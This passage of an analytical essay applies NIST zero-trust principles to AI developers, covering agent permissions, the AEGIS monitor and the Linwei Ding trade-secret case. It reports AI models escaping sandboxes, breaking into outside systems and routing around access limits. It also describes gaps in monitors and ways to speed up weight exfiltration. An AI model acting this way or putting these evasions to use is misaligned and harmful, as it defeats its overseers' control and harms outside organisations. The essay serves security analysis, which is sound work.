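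Delegation fits tenet 3 much better than the other two arrangements, but someone has to write the list before anyone knows where the investigation will lead. The agent may find that the fault began in an earlier checkpoint that isn't on the list. If a person has to approve each addition, a team with 100 agents that each make five extra requests a day must make 500 decisions daily. A developer could let the policy engine approve additions automatically for logs and small test models, and keep human approval for the weights of unreleased frontier models.

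### NIST's work on agent identity since then

In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks companies and public bodies how they should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper sets no requirements, but NIST proposes to adapt existing methods of managing identity and access.

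According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST would next run a demonstration in its laboratories with commercially available products, leading to a practical guide. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo, who co-wrote NIST's paper, was due to discuss them and NIST's next steps at a conference session on 10 November.

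AI developers therefore have to design their own delegation rules for now. The eventual guide may not help them much with clusters, because the proposed demonstration covers agents in "enterprise settings". NIST's 2025 zero-trust guide also focused on those settings.

### Checking an agent's actions against its task

An agent with a carefully limited credential can still misuse it. Li and colleagues are concerned with what they call a hijacked authorised agent, one that follows an attacker's instructions while it holds its user's valid credentials. Authentication and authorization both succeed, so neither reveals the problem. Their system, AEGIS, compares what the agent does with limits set for its job:

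1. Before the job starts, the user writes a profile of limits, or takes one from a template, or has a language model derive it from the task description. The profile covers files, amounts of data, network addresses, tools, running time and contact with other agents.
2. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the scheduler, so that an attacker can't substitute a more generous one.
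3. Monitoring software in each machine's operating system records when the agent opens a file, moves data, connects to the network or starts a program. Once a second, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also compares the activity of different agents.
5. If the agent has broken a limit, AEGIS responds according to the severity. It can slow the job down, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

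In NIST's terms, the verifier is roughly a policy engine, and the scheduler does much of the enforcement. AEGIS extends tenet 6 from checking who is using the access to checking whether the use still matches the task.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a single machine with 256 processor cores. They staged four types of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve about half a second after they began. This delay depends mainly on how often the monitor reports. The monitor reported every second, and the attacks began halfway between reports. When it reported every ten seconds, detection took five seconds.

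Detecting an attack within half a second can limit the theft of model weights. A 10-gigabit connection could carry about 600 megabytes in that time, less than a thousandth of a terabyte model. But it could carry the few lines of code in a new training method many times over. In the tests, the attacks had typically sent no more than about 500 bytes by the time AEGIS detected them. AEGIS doesn't prevent the first forbidden action, and the half second doesn't include any delay between detection and stopping the job.

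The team also compared AEGIS with simpler defences on prepared records of the same four attacks.

| Defence | Attack types detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with all its checks | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without its list of known attack patterns | 3 of 4 |
| Inspecting outbound network traffic for leaks | 2 of 4 |
| Auditing file access | 2 of 4 |
| Strict sandboxing | 2 of 4 |
| Analysing each agent's behaviour separately | 0 of 4 |
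| AEGIS with limits on file locations only | 0 of 4 |

The failure of behaviour analysis fits Google's finding that its Facade detector can't catch people who misuse files that are part of their own job. A hijacked agent's actions also look plausible for its role. Still, Li and colleagues built the competing defences themselves and tried only four attacks, so a mature commercial detector might do better than zero.

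In the last row, a list of permitted folders caught nothing on its own. That matters to any company that wants a quick version of this defense, because such a list is the most obvious way to apply least privilege to an agent. The list of known attack patterns is also off by default, so an operator who installs AEGIS without changing the settings shouldn't assume the full result.

### How far the AEGIS result carries

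AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows, but these contained only 42 actions. If the 42 were a random sample of normal work, a false-alarm rate as high as about 7% would still be consistent with seeing none. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would cause about 70 false alarms daily. The real rate may be far lower, but measuring it would require a much larger test.

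The protection also depends on the profile. If the profile allows too much, the extra access isn't a violation and AEGIS won't report it. Li and colleagues recommend human review of the profiles where security matters most. For a routine job such as converting a dataset, a reviewer could check the limits in a minute. It is harder to set limits for a task like "find out why the new model makes mistakes about dates", because a tight profile will keep interrupting the agent and a loose one may let it read every checkpoint in the project.

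The AEGIS design assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system, the monitoring software or the scheduler. It has one central verifier, which the team doesn't consider ready for systems with thousands of machines. AEGIS monitors requests to the operating system, but GPUs in a training cluster bypass the operating system when they exchange data, so AEGIS would presumably miss those exchanges. It is therefore better suited to the machines where agents read files and write code than to the training job itself.

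The performance overhead looks acceptable in these tests. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at one report a second. Monitoring slowed file reading by 28% in a worst-case test that only read files. In a simulation of mixed work, the total overhead was about 1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions in 2026

AEGIS was a response to outside attackers, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened without any. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, gives the company's account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to attack computer systems and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

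Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. The search provides little evidence about agents that misuse permissions inside the company, since they could do so without accessing the internet.

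In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute intentionally gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, which was standard in its security tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

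These were security tests with some safeguards switched off, so the rate of nine in 43 can't be applied to ordinary research. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups less serious cases from elsewhere into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

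In several of these cases, the agent hit a restriction and looked for another way to finish its task. A person with the same access might have stopped and asked. Access rules written for employees implicitly rely on that kind of judgment, because a company can leave a permission a little too broad if it expects people to know what they shouldn't do with it.

### Which changes apply zero trust

Both companies changed their research environments during the year. Some changes apply NIST's tenets, and others cut off a whole environment regardless of what the agent inside it is doing.

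| Change | Company | Tenet or isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights | Anthropic | Tenet 3: least privilege for each session |
| Internal services verify each other's identity before communicating | Anthropic | Tenet 2: no trust based on location |
| Closer monitoring of activity on each machine | Anthropic | Tenets 5 and 7: monitoring and collecting information |
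| Checking a sandbox's settings before every security test | Anthropic and its outside testers | Tenet 5: no machine taken on trust |
| Software that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test and ends the task | Anthropic | Tenet 6: checks during the session |
| Blocking all outbound traffic from clusters by default | Anthropic | Isolation, unless exceptions depend on the job |
| Removing live internet access from training or evaluations | OpenAI and Anthropic | Isolation |

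Anthropic had started most of the access changes before it disclosed the July incidents. In April, its security team began a company-wide effort to harden defences, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It acknowledged in August that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Even excellent access rules for the weights would not have prevented the incidents, because the models were working in someone else's environment and didn't need the weights.

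The software that blocks escape attempts is probably the closest to NIST's model. It examines an action before the agent carries it out, refuses it if necessary and alerts a person. Rose and colleagues thought in 2020 that the biggest risk with automated security tools of this kind was that they would block harmless actions or allow harmful ones. Human reviewers of Anthropic's training environments had already made a related mistake by dismissing correct warnings as false alarms and leaving flawed environments in use.

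The strictest measure was removing internet access. In October, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluating frontier models, with several layers of isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for later stages. The company tests a model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely when staff begin to use it.

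OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. This requirement falls outside both zero trust and isolation because it concerns whether the work should go ahead at all. A policy engine would normally check only whether the job may read its data.

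An offline environment blocks every internet request without evaluating it, whether an agent wants to download a harmless code library or attack a website. Rose and colleagues considered cutting a resource off from the network entirely and called it disproportionately restrictive in most cases, because it could stop people from doing their work. OpenAI evidently decided that frontier training was an exception. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the company's reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. If monitoring can't tell a safe request from a dangerous one, checking each request offers little protection.

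Isolation also protects outsiders, which zero trust mostly does not. NIST's tenets protect an organisation's own resources from whoever requests them. When an agent submits a form on someone else's website, the AI developer's policy engine has no gateway in front of that website, so the developer can protect outsiders only by controlling what leaves its own network. It could use a gateway that decides on each request, approving particular destinations for particular jobs. This would be closer to zero trust and would let agents read software documentation, for example. But an agent that can send requests to an approved website can also fill in its forms, unless the gateway checks what the agent sends.

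An agent in an offline environment still has its credentials. OpenAI's models compromised internal research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and removing the internet connection would not by itself have stopped them from moving between the internal systems. Credentials limited to one task would help, as would Anthropic's rule that services must verify each other. Both measures work only if the agent has to go through the gateway. Anthropic noted that OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, and a similar flaw in an enforcement point could let an agent reach a resource without any access decision.

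## Does zero trust remove the need to trust staff?

AI agents sometimes misuse permissions that an employee would have left alone, so developers have written stricter rules for them. A developer might hope that equally strict rules would let it stop relying on its employees' good conduct too. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Staff can reach only what their current task needs.
2. The company detects or blocks any misuse of that access.
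3. What one person can take is therefore small.
4. So the developer doesn't need its staff to be trustworthy.

The argument covers only theft. A researcher who is allowed to change the training code could damage a model without stealing anything, possibly by altering a single line.

### Access that fits the task

Least privilege works well for blocking access that a person plainly doesn't need. For example, a policy engine can deny a pretraining researcher access to the payroll files and most other teams' checkpoints.

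In research, the person who requests access is often the only one who knows what the task needs. If a researcher asks for twelve checkpoints to trace a fault, an approver can't easily tell that two would have been enough. The approver has to rely on the researcher's description of the work, so the check still depends partly on the researcher's honesty.

A company can reduce how much it has to trust its staff. It can let researchers query a model without reading its weights, as RAND suggests, and it can require multi-party approval, so that a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague. Both measures protect weights quite well.

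But even if people can access only what their work requires, whoever writes the training code must still be able to read it. Rose and colleagues expect that when accounts can open only what their users need for their normal work, attackers will target the accounts that can open what they want. Rose and colleagues have phishing and similar tricks in mind, but bribery would also work, as it did with the help-desk worker Philip Cummings. Narrower access leaves fewer people able to steal the weights but gives outsiders more reason to approach each of them.

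### What NIST concedes about insiders

Rose and colleagues expect zero trust to keep an account from reaching resources it has no permission to use, whether its credentials were stolen or its owner is dishonest. They concede that a malicious insider can still open whatever the account's permissions cover. In their example, someone with a personnel employee's account and work laptop could still open the employee database.

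A dishonest employee, unlike a thief with a stolen password, passes every login and device check, so discussing the two threats together hides an important difference.

NIST's best answer is the contextual trust algorithm, which takes recent behaviour into account. Rose and colleagues write that it is more likely than a perimeter-based network to catch an insider quickly. That is a fairly modest claim, and false alarms limit how sensitive a company can make the algorithm. The algorithm also has little evidence to use when employees read documents their jobs require, because the suspicious behaviour comes later, when the documents leave the company.

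### The case of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees, so he didn't have to steal a password or break into anything to get them.

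Google had also created BeyondCorp, and its defences had much in common with zero trust. Google authenticated each device before letting it onto the corporate network, required two-factor login and logged file transfers. A data loss prevention system, which detects confidential material leaving the company, monitored certain transfers. Another system compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Prosecutors had reason to present these measures favourably, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.

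The indictment alleges that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The first charges, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced in March 2024, cited over 500. The case matches the one Thiergart mentioned in her talk. According to The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business, a member of Google's security team testified that the company's software missed the uploads because Ding's way of copying the documents had removed details it used to recognise confidential files.

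Google did notice a later upload of 66 files in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and wasn't planning to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted the company's information, and the investigator closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, and had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier. A colleague was scanning his badge in California so that he appeared to be at the office. Google's location check should have detected the mismatch between badge and laptop, but according to The Wire China it didn't.

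In late December, someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google suspended Ding's network access about an hour later, then searched its older logs. It found the 2022 and 2023 uploads 587 days after the first one.

The evidence had been in the logs all along, but Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If that rate was typical and each file counted as one event, Ding's 1,000 files made up about one in two million events over the period when he was taking them.

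### The outcome in court

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties (ruling quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

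The theft convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

How much harm he did is unclear. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, and that a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from them. His lawyers described the files as personal notes.

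### Which tenets could have helped

Tenet 7, which calls for collecting information and using it, could probably have helped most. Google had collected the records but apparently didn't search them properly until the tip arrived. If on 8 December the investigator had gone through Ding's earlier uploads, Google would have known about the thefts three weeks sooner. The timing may have mattered, because the U.S. Department of Justice reported that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

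Tenet 4 lets access depend on circumstances such as location. Google already had such a rule, which automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China and certain other countries. Yet prosecutors alleged that Ding uploaded the December files from Google's network while he was in China. Either the limits didn't cover such uploads or the system didn't apply them to him.

Under tenet 3, Google might have given him access to fewer documents. The stolen files included designs for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while the indictment describes his job mainly in terms of GPUs. But The Wire China reported that he worked with both, so stricter limits might not have reduced his access much. Google did refuse him some of the internal documents he tried to open two days after resigning.

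Tenet 5 would have made little difference, because he used a Google-issued laptop. The extra logins in tenet 6 wouldn't have stopped him either, since he could have passed them all.

This is a single case, and it became public because the defences failed. Google may have stopped other thefts that nobody outside the company has heard of. Still, a company with far more security staff than most AI developers missed the theft of more than 1,000 files for over a year, and learned of it from an outsider. A developer that relied on detection instead of honest employees would be taking a large risk.

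None of the seven tenets directly limits where people may send a file once they have opened it. A rule against uploads to personal accounts would have blocked the route Ding used.

### Limits on what leaves the network

Outbound controls can limit where data goes, how much of it leaves, or both. They are useful partly because a company often can't see what its staff are sending. Rose and colleagues note that monitoring tools may be unable to read much, possibly most, of the traffic on a network. The tools can still record where encrypted traffic is going, and a gateway can measure how much there is.

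A list of permitted destinations blocks traffic to all others. OpenAI used such a list on its research supercomputers in 2024, and Anthropic has since started blocking all outbound traffic from its clusters by default. The list has to be specific, though. Ding's personal account was on Google's own cloud service, which his colleagues presumably used for legitimate work. A rule that approved the whole service would have let his uploads through, so the gateway would have had to distinguish between accounts.

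Model weights are so large that limiting how fast data can leave a system makes them slow to steal. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in May 2025, it reported preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the environments where it keeps its weights. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to remove a model before someone noticed.

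Transfer time is the size of the data in bits divided by the connection speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table compares this with two smaller thefts. The middle row is based on the 14,000 pages that The Wire China reported in Ding's case, at an assumed 200 kilobytes a page.

| What the thief sends | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
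|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 14,000 pages of documents, 2.8 gigabytes | 2 seconds | 4 minutes | 6 hours |
| Description of a method, 100 kilobytes | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

A strict limit on transfer speed gives a security team much more time to catch someone stealing weights. A team that needs a week to investigate an alarm would be far too late at 100 megabits a second, but at 1 megabit a second the thief would have less than a tenth of the model by then.

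Limiting transfer speed only helps if someone eventually detects the theft. In the 587 days between Ding's first uploads and Google's discovery of them, a connection of 1 megabit a second could have carried about six terabytes. Constant traffic for that long would be much easier to notice than occasional uploads, but a developer would be wise to limit the total amount transferred as well as the speed.

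A thief could also shorten the transfer by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This makes the file a quarter of the size and reduces 93 days to 23, with some loss of quality. If the limit applied to each person separately, ten accomplices could divide the full 16-bit file and finish in about nine days. The limit should therefore cover the whole environment, so honest researchers have to share it. If 500 researchers each downloaded ten one-megabyte charts a day, they would use a 1-megabit connection for about 11 hours, which is workable but leaves little room for other downloads. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage drive.

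### Small files and large losses

The third step of the argument fails for methods. In that step, "small" refers to the amount of data a person can take, but the conclusion needs the loss to be small, and a short file can be very valuable. To make a 100-kilobyte description take 93 days to transfer, a company would have to limit the connection to about a tenth of a bit per second. At that speed, a single letter of an email would take more than a minute.

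A thief who has only a method still needs GPUs, data and skilled staff to use it, whereas stolen weights are nearly ready to run. Losing a method may therefore do less immediate damage, but a competitor can reuse it. A method that cut training costs by 10% would save a competitor $20 million on a $200 million run, and might save a similar amount on the next.

A thief may not need a file, because people remember how things work and, according to RAND's report on algorithmic insights, can reveal a method in conversation. The Wire China describes a chat in which the head of a Chinese start-up asked Ding to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that they covered the documents but not what someone knew after leaving the job. He may have been wrong about the law, but no gateway could have stopped him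 from telling the engineers what he remembered.

### Distrust of signals and distrust of people

The name "zero trust" can lead people to expect too much of it. A network address is weak evidence of who sent a request, so zero trust requires stronger evidence, such as a security key and a report on the laptop's condition. With enough such evidence, Google could be nearly certain that a request came from Ding on his own work laptop.

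Stronger proof of identity doesn't show whether someone will misuse the documents they request, and neither does the time of the request or the person's location. Past behaviour offers some indication, but by the prosecutors' account Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload.

A defender of the argument could answer that a company doesn't need to know its employees' intentions if it can limit what they can do. For weights, this is largely right. Suppose all 1,000 employees of a developer could once reach the weights from the internal network, and stricter gateways and outbound limits leave only 20 who can copy them. The company then depends much less on the honesty of the other 980. If each copy also needs two approvals, even those 20 can't easily act alone. But if 300 employees know how the new ordering of training data works, the company still depends on all 300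 to keep it secret.

Zero trust can reduce the number of people a developer has to trust with its weights, and the damage each of them could do alone. It does much less to protect methods, so the developer still has to choose its staff carefully and give them reasons to stay loyal. Someone must also run the policy engine, and that person can change the rules for everyone else.
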